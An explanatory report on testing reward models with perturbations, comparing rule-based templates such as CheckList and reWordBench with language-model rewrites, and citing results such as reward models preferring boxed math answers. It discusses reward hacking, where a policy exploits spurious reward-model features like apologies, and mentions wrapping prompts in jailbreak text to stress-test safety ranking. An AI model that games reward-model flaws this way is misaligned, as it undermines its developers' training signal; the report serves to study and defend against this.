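# Building Perturbation Tests for Reward Models: Templates Versus Language Models

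## Reward models and tests that change their inputs

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that stands in for human preference. Chatbot developers use one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy toward responses that scored well. The score is also useful without training the policy, in best-of-n sampling, where a system draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

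A perturbation suite tests a reward model by changing its inputs. Each test alters an existing prompt or response in a known way, such as adding typos or replacing a correct fact with a wrong one, and checks whether the score or ranking responds as specified in advance. Either a fixed rule or a language model can make the change, and the choice affects what the suite can find and how much to trust the findings.

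### How a reward model learns, and what its errors cost

The training data are preference pairs: a prompt $x$ with two responses, one that annotators labelled better (the chosen response, $y_c$) and one that they labelled worse (the rejected response, $y_r$). In the standard design, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes in detail, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, $r(x, y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, converts two such numbers into a probability that the chosen response wins:

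$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a 2-point lead for the chosen response gives about 0.88. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so the score has no fixed zero. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, and the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore weak evidence about which answer is better.

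Generative reward models have no scoring layer. A model of this kind is a language model that receives grading instructions, the prompt and usually both responses, then writes a verdict. Testers can still get a number from it. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that such models gave to the tokens "A" and "B", which stood for the two responses.

An optimiser searches for high scores, and some of the highest may come from the reward model's mistakes, which makes those mistakes harder to tolerate than a little noise. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a policy can give three responses to a prompt. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because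 it mixes true quality with a spurious feature that is strong in the third response. The model ranks the two common responses correctly, but a policy that maximises the score moves to the third, which is the worst. A test set of ordinary outputs would have contained that response about once in fifty draws.

Real spurious features can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. As optimisation continues against such an error, the score can keep rising while quality stalls and then falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, credits Gao and colleagues with showing that the gap between score and quality grows with the strength of optimisation, along predictable curves.

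Milder errors can also harm training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In the first, a bad output scores higher than the best one, which can lead the policy to exploit the error. In the second, a bad output gets a middling score. If that score is above the policy's current average, training can stall near the bad output even though the best output scores higher. A test suite that looks only for the first kind would therefore miss some harmful errors.

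### Testing without a correct score

The obvious test compares the reward model's rankings with human labels on pairs of answers that were not in its training data. This is useful, but every new pair needs a label, and the result averages over whatever features those pairs have. The raw scores can't be checked this way, because no one knows the correct score for a given answer.

Software testers call this the oracle problem: they can run the program, but they have no independent means of telling whether its output is right. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, gets around it by checking a relation between two outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation as an implication. For two inputs and a system $f$:

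$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

If the inputs stand in relation $\mathcal{R}_i$ (one is a paraphrase of the other), the outputs should stand in relation $\mathcal{R}_o$ (they are equal). Cho and colleagues found an error in GPT-4 this way on a task where it had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 answered "neutral" for the original text and "entailment" for a paraphrase, so a tester could tell that at least one answer was wrong without knowing which.

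Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe four steps in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*: obtain a source input, transform it, run the system on both versions, and check whether the expected relation holds. None of these steps requires a human label, so the number of tests can grow very large. Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 tests on three language models.

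A violation counts as a fault only if the input relation actually held. For example, a "paraphrase" that changes the meaning should change the output. When Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand, only around 60% were genuine faults. They attributed most of the false alarms to limits of metamorphic testing on natural language, and using a language model to make the changes did not remove the problem.

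For reward models, two kinds of expected relation do most of the work. An invariance relation holds when the change should make no difference. Wu and colleagues use a prompt that asks for two animal species living in the ocean, with the response "Dolphin and shark." Turn the response into "Shark and dolphin." and the score should stay about where it was:

$$r(x, y) \approx r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$$

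where the tildes mark the changed versions. A directional relation holds when the change should move the score a particular way. Replace the shark with a giraffe and the score should fall. A suite needs both kinds, because a broken reward model that returned zero for everything would pass every invariance test.

Directional relations take some care to write. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, a system that designs tests for language-model judges, give an example for a toxicity scorer. The base text is a dry account of a neighbourhood energy audit. The changed version adds a sentence, free of swear words, that compares a local association to a daycare room which needs its documents in large print with pictures. The expected relation is

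$$s_{\text{aug}} \geq s_{\text{base}} - \varepsilon$$

where $s_{\text{base}}$ and $s_{\text{aug}}$ are the toxicity scores before and after the addition, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for random variation between runs. This is quite a lenient relation. A scorer that ignored the insult entirely would return the same number twice and pass. To catch that failure a tester would have to require an actual rise.

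The right relation also depends on what the scorer is for. Ludwick and Hsiao point out that extra relevant detail should lower a concision score and can raise a coverage score. For a general reward model, "what people prefer" doesn't settle whether extra detail should raise or lower the score, because readers want it in some answers and find it padding in others. Any test suite that requires longer answers to score the same or lower therefore rests on a judgement about human preference that someone could reasonably dispute.

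### The parts of a suite

A test suite starts with seed pairs, which are preference pairs from an existing dataset whose labels the tester trusts. A recipe then describes one kind of change and its expected relation, such as "Put two spelling mistakes in each response; the ranking should not change." Applying this recipe to a thousand seed pairs can produce a thousand test cases.

The generator then applies the recipe to each seed. It may be a fixed rule, such as a script that swaps neighbouring letters, which produces a template transformation, or a language model instructed to add plausible typos, which produces a model rewrite.

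After the generator produces the cases, a check discards those that went wrong. Ludwick and Hsiao consider a case valid only if the recipe suits the scorer, the text actually carries out the recipe, and the expected relation applies to that particular text. A case can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a generator told to add a harmless sentence may add exactly one sentence, as the recipe required, but that sentence may contradict the answer.

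The last part is the scoring rule, which turns the reward model's outputs into a result. It sets how large a change counts as a violation and how to combine many cases into one figure. Wu and colleagues report the ranking accuracy drop, which is the decrease, in percentage points, in how often the reward model ranks the chosen response first.

The generator can be a rule or a language model. The seeds, the check and the scoring rule can stay the same in either case, and so can the recipe for many kinds of change. This lets us compare the two generators, as the rest of this report does.

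### Scores, rankings, and which response to change

A test can measure either the raw score or the ranking of the two responses, and the results can disagree. Suppose a recipe wraps a response in rows of quotation marks. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Case (invented scores) | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Bradley-Terry probability | Chosen ranked first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
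| Original pair | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Both responses in quotation marks | 0.3 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Only the chosen response in quotation marks | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.45 | No |

Adding quotation marks to both responses lowers the chosen response's score by 1.7 and the rejected response's score by 1.4. The reward model badly fails a raw-score invariance test, but it passes the ranking test because the chosen response still scores higher.

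Whether the lower scores are errors is debatable. The quotation marks don't change the meaning, but a reader could fairly find them ugly and mark the answer down. For this reason, Wu and colleagues mainly test the ranking. If both responses get the same change, their order should stay the same even where a lower score is fair. There is also a mathematical reason to test rankings. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward equal to the true reward plus a constant is numerically wrong on every response but still ranks them all perfectly, so best-of-n selection is unaffected.

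Raw scores still matter. Wu and colleagues found changes that barely reduced ranking accuracy but drastically altered the scores, and they warn that such swings may make reinforcement learning unstable. Neither measure can replace the other. *EST-PRM* (2026) illustrates this with process reward models, which score the steps of a chain of reasoning. If a change that leaves correctness alone raises the scores of right and wrong chains equally, the scores are inflated but just as informative as before. If it shuffles the scores within their old range, the scores are not inflated on average, but they become less closely linked to correctness.

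The Bradley-Terry probability is an intermediate measure between the raw score and the ranking. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the model's confidence in the chosen response and compares it before and after a perturbation for each pair. A reward model counts as unsuitable under a perturbation only when the loss of confidence is both statistically significant and larger than a margin the tester has set. This method detects damage that a ranking test would miss, such as when a large lead shrinks to almost nothing but the chosen response still ranks first.

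Aggregate accuracy can also hide flips. Suppose an edit that should change no rankings flips ten out of 100 pairs, five from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. The ranking accuracy drop is zero because the changes cancel out.

The last row of the table shows a one-sided perturbation, which changes only one response, unlike a two-sided perturbation, which changes both. When only the chosen response has the quotation marks, the reward model scores it below the rejected one. That could be a serious bias, or it could be fair if the two answers were close in quality and the marks really do make one worse. The one-sided test is more sensitive but harder to interpret.

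Changing only one response is also closer to the situation in which a reward model does harm. An optimiser compares responses that differ, and if only some contain an apology, a reward model with a fixed bonus for apologies will score those too high. If a test adds an apology to both responses in a pair, both scores rise by the same amount and the ranking holds, so the model passes despite having the flaw that a policy would exploit. A third design makes opposite changes to the two responses, as Wu and colleagues do when they add comments that label good code "bad" and bad code "good". This puts the most strain on the ranking, but few real inputs look like that.

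### Four standards for a suite

This report compares the generators on four standards. Coverage is the range of a reward model's plausible weaknesses that the suite tests. Realism is how closely the changed texts resemble the prompts and responses the reward model will receive in use. Scale is how many test cases a builder can produce for a given amount of money and human work. Control is the degree to which a perturbation changes its target attribute, the property it is meant to change, and nothing else.

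Improving a test on one of these standards can weaken it on another. Wu and colleagues sort most of their changes into "controlled" ones, where a template guarantees that the meaning is preserved, and "naturalistic" ones, which imitate the noise of real inputs without that guarantee. Their model-written paraphrases are naturalistic. The value of scale is easy to overstate, because a large suite with many invalid cases mostly produces false alarms. Language models need the closest checking on control, because they can introduce their own style along with the change the tester wanted.

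## Perturbations made by rules and templates

Much of the technique behind template transformations is older than reward models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language-processing systems such as sentiment analysers, which label a text positive, negative or neutral.

### Word lists and perturbation functions

CheckList can build test sentences from scratch. The tester writes a sentence with slots and a list of words for each slot, and the software fills the slots with every possible combination. The template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." produces "I didn't love the food." and many similar sentences. All of them should have negative sentiment, so nobody has to label them one by one.

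This procedure is a Cartesian product, and the number of sentences is the product of the lengths of the lists. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTestForge*, print a template of this sort with all of its lists:

"{neg}, given {neutral}, that {i} {pos_verb_present} {the} {air_noun}."

There are three openings (such as "I don't think"), two neutral asides, two pronouns, eight positive verbs, three determiners and three nouns:

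$$3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 8 \times 3 \times 3 = 864$$

One of the 864 sentences is "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight." A ninth verb would add another 108 sentences.

These are 864 versions of one idea, that a negation can sit far from the verb it negates. An analyser that fails on one will probably fail on hundreds, so the count greatly overstates the evidence. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, had the same problem with a test of language-model judges, which combined 42 questions with 91 pairs of names to make 3,822 items. To check that a few odd questions weren't driving their main result, they also tallied it question by question. For the most fragile judge, it held in 41 of the 42.

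Ribeiro and colleagues ran a small user study that compared testing with and without templates. Eighteen people, in three groups of six, had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided wrote about 7 cases per test and found an average of 2.2 serious bugs each. The second group got a list of language abilities to test, wrote 5 cases per test and found 5.5 bugs. The third got the list and the template tools, wrote 198 cases per test and found 6.2 bugs. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the list. Ribeiro and colleagues report that people without templates often missed bugs because their cases were too similar, but with such small groups, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 is weak evidence of whether templates help people find more bugs.

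CheckList's other method is the perturbation function, which changes existing text. One function swaps two neighbouring letters ("thanks" becomes "thakns"), another replaces a place name, and a third appends a random Twitter handle or link. Ribeiro and colleagues ran these on unlabelled tweets about airlines. Appending a handle or link changed 24.8% of the predictions of Amazon's commercial sentiment analyser, not counting changes that moved the predicted probability by 0.1 or less.

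Perturbation functions suit reward models better than slot templates do. A slot template for a preference test would have to produce a prompt, a good answer and a worse answer, and realistic answers are too long and varied to assemble from word lists. A perturbation function can start from an existing preference pair, which already contains all three.

### The rules in reWordBench

Wu and colleagues apply 28 transformations to RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs for testing reward models. Twenty-five are fixed rules. Of the other three, one uses a language model to paraphrase the text, and two pass it through translation or speech models.

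| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Added quotation marks | Dolphin and shark. | """"""""""Dolphin and shark."""""""""" |
| Spaced punctuation | sharks, whales, and dolphins. | sharks , whales , and dolphins . |
| Vacuous phrases | Dolphin and shark. | Dolphin and shark. and true is true and false is not true … |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | Dolphin and shark. | Dolphni and shark. |
| Keyboard typos | live in the ocean | live on the pcean |
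| Code minification | `return [x for x in values if isinstance(x, int)]` | `return[A for A in values if isinstance(A,int)]` |
| Misleading comment | `return values` | `return values # good` |

The simplest rules wrap the text or add something to it. One adds ten quotation marks to each end of the prompt and of both responses. Another appends a random handle or link that belongs to no real account, and a third appends five vacuous phrases. Two harsher rules copy the chosen response into the prompt, before or after the question, with an instruction to ignore it. The harshest rules encode the prompt with a simple cipher, such as Rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They add a note explaining the cipher and leave the responses in plain English.

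Character-noise rules change letters inside words. One rule swaps two neighbouring letters in half of the words, while others replace, insert or delete a letter in 30% of them. A version that picks replacements from adjacent keys on a Qwerty keyboard produces errors more like human typos. A homoglyph rule replaces letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e", so the reward model receives different characters but a human reader sees no difference.

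The rules for Python code rely on a program's behaviour being exactly defined. A minifier renames variables and removes spaces without changing what the program does. Comments don't affect it either, so Wu and colleagues could add their misleading "good" and "bad" labels. A milder version labels both programs "bad". Another rule appends each program to the other. This could change the result of other code, but every Python example in RewardBench ends with a return statement, so the appended code never runs.

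A few frames test safety by wrapping a harmful request in human-written jailbreak text from a public collection. This clearly changes the prompt's meaning, but the reward model should still rank a refusal above an answer that complies.

### Swapping the answer format

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the chosen response always puts its final answer in a box, using the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, and the rejected response always gives its answer under a "# Answer" header. This accidental difference means a reward model could rank every pair correctly by preferring boxes, without checking any mathematics. Wu and colleagues suspected that reward models had learned to do this, so they wrote a rule that swaps the two formats.

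In one problem, triangle ABC is inscribed in a circle with AB as the diameter, the angle at A is 14°, and the task is to find the angle at B. The chosen response places the right angle at C and correctly gets 180 − (14 + 90) = 76. The rejected response places the right angle at B and answers 90. The swap puts 76 under the header and 90 in the box without changing either argument, so the chosen response should still score higher.

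| Reward model | Accuracy before | After the swap | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 73% | 23 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91% | 71% | 19 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 80% | 15 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 97% | 83% | 15 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 93% | 80% | 13 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 98% | 91% | 8 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 91% | 86% | 6 |
| Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 84% | 79% | 5 |
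| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 55% | 53% | 2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 94% | 95% | −1 |

(Some drops differ by a point from the subtraction because of rounding.)

The worst-affected model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. InternLM2-20B's accuracy didn't fall, so high accuracy on these pairs doesn't require the shortcut. We can learn little from QRM's small drop, because its accuracy was 55%, close to chance, before the perturbation. The four largest drops were all in models from one developer, Skywork. Shared training data could explain this, but we can't tell from the table.

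A little algebra makes clear what the swap measures. Suppose that the chosen response's lead in a given pair is the sum of two parts: $m$, which comes from the mathematics, and $f$, the advantage that a box has over a header. The swap leaves $m$ alone and reverses $f$:

$$\text{lead before} = m + f, \qquad \text{lead after} = m - f$$

If $f$ is positive, the ranking goes from right to wrong whenever $m$ lies between $-f$ and $f$, meaning that format affected the ranking more than the mathematics did. On this reading, Skywork-Reward-Llama's drop means that format outweighed content in roughly 23% of the pairs. The leads before and after the swap also give $m$ and $f$ for a single pair. If the lead goes from 1.5 to −0.5 (invented numbers), half the sum gives $m = 0.5$ and half the difference gives $f = 1.0$. This all assumes that the two effects add up, which is unlikely to be exactly true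 in a neural network. The raw scores are at least consistent with this reading, since Wu and colleagues found that the swap lowered the scores of chosen responses and raised those of rejected ones.

The subtraction works only if $m$ stays fixed, and a rule is better than a language model at keeping it fixed. The format is a fixed string of characters, so a script can find the box, move its contents and leave the reasoning untouched. A language model given the same instruction might also tidy the notation or repair the faulty step about the right angle, which would change $m$.

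Even this rule changes more than the box. In the example Wu and colleagues print, the rejected response gains the words "The answer is" to introduce its new box, and the chosen response now states 76° twice, once in the working and once under the header. These additions probably matter much less than the box. Since they are visible and the same in every case, a tester could check this by adding them without moving the box.

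### Reproducible edits and an adjustable dose

Rules take almost no resources to run. Ryu and colleagues' rules need only Python's standard library, and with a fixed random seed they produce the same typos every time. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a similar setup, with one fixed seed and a saved copy of every changed prompt, so that every judge tested receives the same text. Writing the rules takes more work. Xing and colleagues estimate that a person needs about an hour to write five to seven CheckList-style templates, and between half a day and two days to write a broad set.

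A fixed seed makes a result repeatable, but the result still depends on which words were selected with that seed. Ryu and colleagues regenerated one of their noise conditions with three more seeds. For a judge built on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 10.9% to 12.4%. A one-point gap between two reward models could therefore be due to chance, so a careful tester would run several seeds before ranking them.

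Rules also let the tester set the dose. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the probability of corrupting each word is

$$p(\alpha) = \alpha \, p_{\max}$$

where $\alpha$ is a severity between 0 and 1. With $p_{\max} = 0.3$, severities of one third, two thirds and 1 put typos in about 10%, 20% and 30% of the words. A series like this says more than a single test. Two reward models may lose the same accuracy at 30% even though one of them had already lost most of it at 10%, and that one is the bigger worry, because light noise is what users actually type.

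Ryu and colleagues found a curve of this worrying shape when they tested judges that decided whether a response favoured one of two people or neither. Typos in about 30% of words changed 240 of the Llama judge's "neither" verdicts to verdicts for one side, and typos in every eligible word changed 403. The lower typo rate, less than a third of the maximum, therefore caused about 60% as many changes.

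A rule's setting doesn't always match the share of tokens it changes. At a setting of 0.3, Ryu and colleagues' rules changed between 16% of the tokens (for punctuation) and 47% (for three rules run in sequence). The three rules' separate shares add up to 69%, but the combined share is lower because they often change the same word. The order of the rules also matters. The slang rule has to run before the typo rule because it uses a dictionary to turn "you" into "u" and would miss a misspelt "you".

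If each word has a 10% chance of a typo, a three-word answer such as "Dolphin and shark." stays unchanged 73% of the time ($0.9^3$), and the reward model then passes without being tested. The longer response in a pair will also get more typos than the shorter one. Choosing an exact number of words to corrupt would ensure that every text changes, and reporting how much of each text changed would show where the amounts still differ.

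Ryu and colleagues treat a dose of 0.3 as closest to authentic writing, because about a quarter of the words in real text messages depart from standard spelling. By that standard, the letter-swapping rule in reWordBench is heavy, since it alters half of all words. Zang and colleagues object to typos in responses because well-trained language models rarely make them, so they keep formatting noise for user prompts and vary the responses in style. That seems right for a reward model that only scores a chatbot's output. Typos in responses can still reveal a fragile reward model, but they are weak evidence of how it will score the responses a policy produces.

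The most useful property of a rule may be that the tester knows the edit character by character. This makes it possible to change one ingredient and hold the rest. Ryu and colleagues wrote two informal-spelling rules with the same misspellings and different sentence endings. One adds internet fillers such as "lol" and "idk", and the other adds particles such as "lah" and "yaar", from Singaporean and Indian English. The Llama judge changed 10.6% of its verdicts under the first and 12.0% under the second, so the particular endings mattered little. (The match isn't perfect, since the particles go on every sentence and the fillers only on some.)

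### Preserving meaning "by construction"

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses reWordBench to evaluate new reward models, states that the benchmark's template edits "guarantee semantic equivalence by construction". This is true of only some of the rules, so someone still needs to check the cases.

Adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation in ordinary prose passes easily because neither change adds or removes a word. Both make the text uglier, but comparing rankings accounts for that.

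The frame that copies the chosen response into the prompt is harder to defend. The user supplies a text, asks the assistant to ignore it, and then receives the same text as the answer. A reasonable person might therefore prefer the other response, so some of the "errors" under this frame may be defensible judgements. Comparing rankings doesn't solve this problem, because only the chosen response matches the pasted text.

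The ciphers preserve a prompt's meaning only for a reader who can decode it. A reward model that fails on them may be bad at ciphers rather than sensitive to superficial wording. The Rot-2 template also seems to contain an error, because its printed note describes a shift of 13 places while the encoded text shifts by 2. An error in a template appears in every case made from it, so adding cases doesn't help, but someone can find the error by reading a single case.

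Wu and colleagues make no such guarantee for character noise, which they class as naturalistic. In one of their examples, the keyboard rule turned "live in the ocean" into "live on the pcean". The first typo produced a real word, "on", and nothing in the rule prevents that. Deleting a random word is riskier, since the word could be "not". Wu and colleagues require a version with a deleted word to stay close to the original on an automatic similarity measure, and they also examined transformed texts by hand. The reading by hand is probably the better safeguard, because a sentence that has lost its "not" still shares nearly all its words with the original.

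*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) sensibly argues that character noise needs no individual checking as long as the tester caps it, because people can read sentences that contain a few typos. The paper's cap is between one and four changes per text. If a change does alter the meaning, the tester has to drop the case or correct its label.

Replacing words with synonyms is less safe than adding typos. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports a test in which an automatic tool made several kinds of change to student answers before a language model graded them. Synonyms reduced the grader's reliability the most. But in the failures that the paper examines, the substitution had altered the meaning or broken the grammar, so the grader may have been right to lower the mark. A tester who assumed that the synonyms preserved meaning would have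 blamed the grader for a fault in the perturbation.

A rule or template determines which characters change, but not how a reader will interpret the new text, and few testers check this. Ryu and colleagues say that their rules preserve meaning by construction and that they ran no human study to confirm it.

### Where rules break

Rules are written for regular text, but prompts and responses contain many exceptions. Putting spaces around every punctuation mark is harmless in ordinary prose, but it turns 3.14 into "3 . 14" and can break a LaTeX command. Wu and colleagues exempt code from this rule but not mathematics. Testers usually respond by protecting the fragile parts of the text. For mathematics and general-knowledge questions, *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) confines typos to the wording of the problem and leaves the answer-format markers alone. In programming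 tasks, it changes only the plain-English description of what the code should do. The item-response-theory study protects words such as "json" and "format", and swaps two letters when its typo library fails to produce a valid typo. These fixes work, but the tester has to anticipate each problem.

*BabelJudge* (2026) uses rules that cut, shuffle and repeat sentences or alter numbers. The rules rely only on spaces, sentence endings and digits, so the same functions run on every language in the benchmark. But they do not account for meaning, so they cannot be used to identify which changes make a response worse. Shuffling sentences ruins a proof but barely affects a list of unrelated tips, and a changed number is a serious error in a dosage but a trivial one in a passing remark about the weather. The expected relation, that the changed response is worse, therefore holds in only some cases.

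Some rules can run only if the better response is already labelled. Two examples are Wu and colleagues' misleading comments, which must put "bad" on the good program, and the frame that pastes the chosen response into the prompt. These rules lose one advantage of perturbation functions, the ability to work on unlabelled text. They also inherit any mistakes in the labels. If annotators picked the wrong program as the better one, the "misleading" comments are accurate, and the test marks a reward model wrong for following them.

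Rules and templates are least able to make changes that require understanding the text. No pattern of characters corresponds to a warmer tone, a more helpful answer or a subtly flawed argument. A script can add "I'm sorry" to the start of a response, but it can't rewrite the whole response to sound apologetic.

This problem affects even length, which looks like the easiest attribute to control. *BabelJudge* tests whether a judge rewards length itself by padding a response with repeats of its own sentences, which makes the response both longer and worse. But repetition is easy to spot. A reward model could mark it down every time and still give high scores to the padding that a policy learns to write, which consists of new, fluent sentences that add nothing.

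## Perturbations written by a language model

A language model can write the fluent, empty padding that a script can't. The tester writes an instruction, and the language model (the generator) applies it to a text. The instruction can name almost any property that a person can describe in words.

### One paraphrase, from instruction to score

The paraphrases in reWordBench show the basic procedure. A language model rewords the prompt and both responses, and the reward model's ranking of the responses should stay the same. Wu and colleagues generated the paraphrases with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. Their instruction is a few lines long and takes one text at a time, so each preference pair requires three calls. Each part of the instruction prevents a failure that would invalidate the test.

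| Part of the instruction | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Triple quotation marks around the text | The generator might obey the prompt instead of rewording it, and reply with two sea animals |
| Maintain the style | A blunt or casual answer might turn into the generator's own polished prose |
| Keep the meaning "completely" the same | The generator might correct the mistake in a rejected response, and the label would no longer hold |
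| Return only the paraphrase, with no preface | A line such as "Here is the paraphrased text:" would become part of the response, and the reward model would score it |

Llama rewrote the prompt about ocean animals as "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea." In the chosen response, it only swapped the dolphin and the shark. It changed the rejected response from "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins" to "The ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including sharks, whales, and dolphins." No automatic filter checks these texts before the reward model scores them.

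These paraphrases are reasonable but not neutral. The chosen response still has three words, while the rejected one grew from eight words to 14 and lost the claim that the animals are common. If a reward model that favors longer responses now ranked the rejected response first, that would be a mistake, because the prompt asked for two species and the rejected response names three. But the tester would attribute the mistake to the rewording, when the extra length caused it.

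Because the slot holds only one text, the generator also rewrites each response without seeing the prompt. This does no harm with the ocean animals, but some prompts restrict the wording of the answer. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a four-line poem with the words peace, sky, race and ground. A paraphraser that saw only the poem could replace "race" with "contest", and the poem would no longer follow the prompt. Including the prompt as background in the generator's instruction would reduce this risk.

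### Round trips through translation and speech

Two transformations in reWordBench fall between a fixed rule and an instructed rewrite. Back-translation translates the text from English to Spanish and back five times, using the freely available OPUS-MT translation models. Back-transcription converts the text to speech with one model and transcribes the audio with another, Whisper. Both apply the same procedure to every input, as a fixed rule does. But neural networks produce the new text, so the tester can't predict the edit, and no instruction guides it.

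Back-transcription imitates the errors that would appear in a reward model's input if users spoke their prompts. In Wu and colleagues' example, the prompt becomes "Name two animals, species that live in the ocean." and the rejected response lists "sharps, whales and dolphins". "Sharps" sounds like "sharks", but a rule based on neighbouring keys would never produce it. The chosen response becomes "Dolphin in Shark." A reader who saw only the new texts might reasonably prefer the rejected response, so this example is a doubtful test of ranking.

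Wu and colleagues put both kinds of round trip through a similarity filter. A model called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), placing texts with similar meanings close together. The filter computes the cosine of the angle between the original's vector $u$ and the changed text's vector $v$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

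The maximum similarity score is 1. If the score is below 0.7, the software generates a new version, and it drops the case after ten failed attempts, which rarely happens. The same measure is used for word deletion but not for paraphrases, which were checked only by reading a small number. The paraphraser has the most freedom to change the meaning, but a similarity filter would be poor at catching its mistakes.

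A similarity filter can miss small changes that alter the meaning, such as a deleted "not" or a single swapped word. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives two sentences about Schrödinger's cat that share 23 of their 24 words. One correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the other wrongly says entanglement. The filter would very probably accept the wrong sentence as a paraphrase of the right one. It can also reject a faithful paraphrase that changes much of the wording. Retrying until an edit passes favours small edits, so the surviving cases may be easier than intended.

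### Changing one property, or making the answer worse

A paraphrase should change nothing that matters. Language models also write two kinds of perturbation that change something on purpose. An attribute rewrite changes one property of a text, such as its sentiment, and keeps the rest. A degradation lowers the quality of an answer in a known way, so the reward model's score should fall.

Liu and colleagues use attribute rewrites to vary style. They start with long answers that use Markdown (marks for headings, bold type and lists), then ask gpt-4o to remove the Markdown and, after that, to condense the result. Each prompt then has three versions of a correct answer and three of an incorrect one, giving nine comparisons. The reward model should score the correct answer higher in all nine, including the three in which the incorrect answer is longer or has more formatting.

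The sentence about entanglement is a degradation, but it barely changed the score from the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B, which gave the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

A word list could replace "superposition" with "entanglement", but only if someone had thought to include that pair. A language model can find the fact that an answer depends on and replace it with a plausible error, in any subject its training covered. It can also attempt changes of tone that a script can't make.

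A language model can make such changes badly. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for measuring how strongly a reward model responds to an attribute, includes examples of GPT-4o rewriting negative film reviews as positive ones. One reviewer called a film the worst, after explaining that they had kindly given it a 2 instead of a 1. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but left the rating alone. The sentiment became positive, but the review no longer made sense, and a reward model could reasonably give it a lower score for that.

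### Crome's rewrites of a single answer

*Crome*, the training method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, has a more elaborate pipeline. It trains reward models on its rewrites, but each rewrite could also serve as a directional test.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generates the perturbations. Given a question with a chosen and a rejected response, it lists five attributes that matter for that question and, for each attribute, five features of a response that would raise or lower it. It then rewrites the chosen response to be significantly worse on one attribute and the same in every other respect, or rewrites the rejected response to be better on one attribute. Finally, a language model checks the new version against the old one and outputs "Pass" or "Fail".

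In one worked example, the user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The chosen response gives greenhouse gas emissions and changes in land use, and explains each. Four of its degraded versions follow.

| Attribute to worsen | What the generator did | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrote that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" instead of trapping heat | Details about water cycling and energy balance disappeared |
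| Clarity | Deleted the explanation of how the gases warm the planet, and an example | The answer became less complete |
| Format | Turned the table into running text | The column headings disappeared |
| Conciseness | Added a chatty opening and repeated several points | A new sentence contradicts an old one |

The checker passed all four. The contradiction in the last row is easy to miss. The original response says that cleared land reflects less sunlight, but the padding says that once the trees are gone, the sunlight "is reflected back, causing warming". If a reward model gives this version a lower score, the tester can't tell whether the padding or the contradiction caused the drop.

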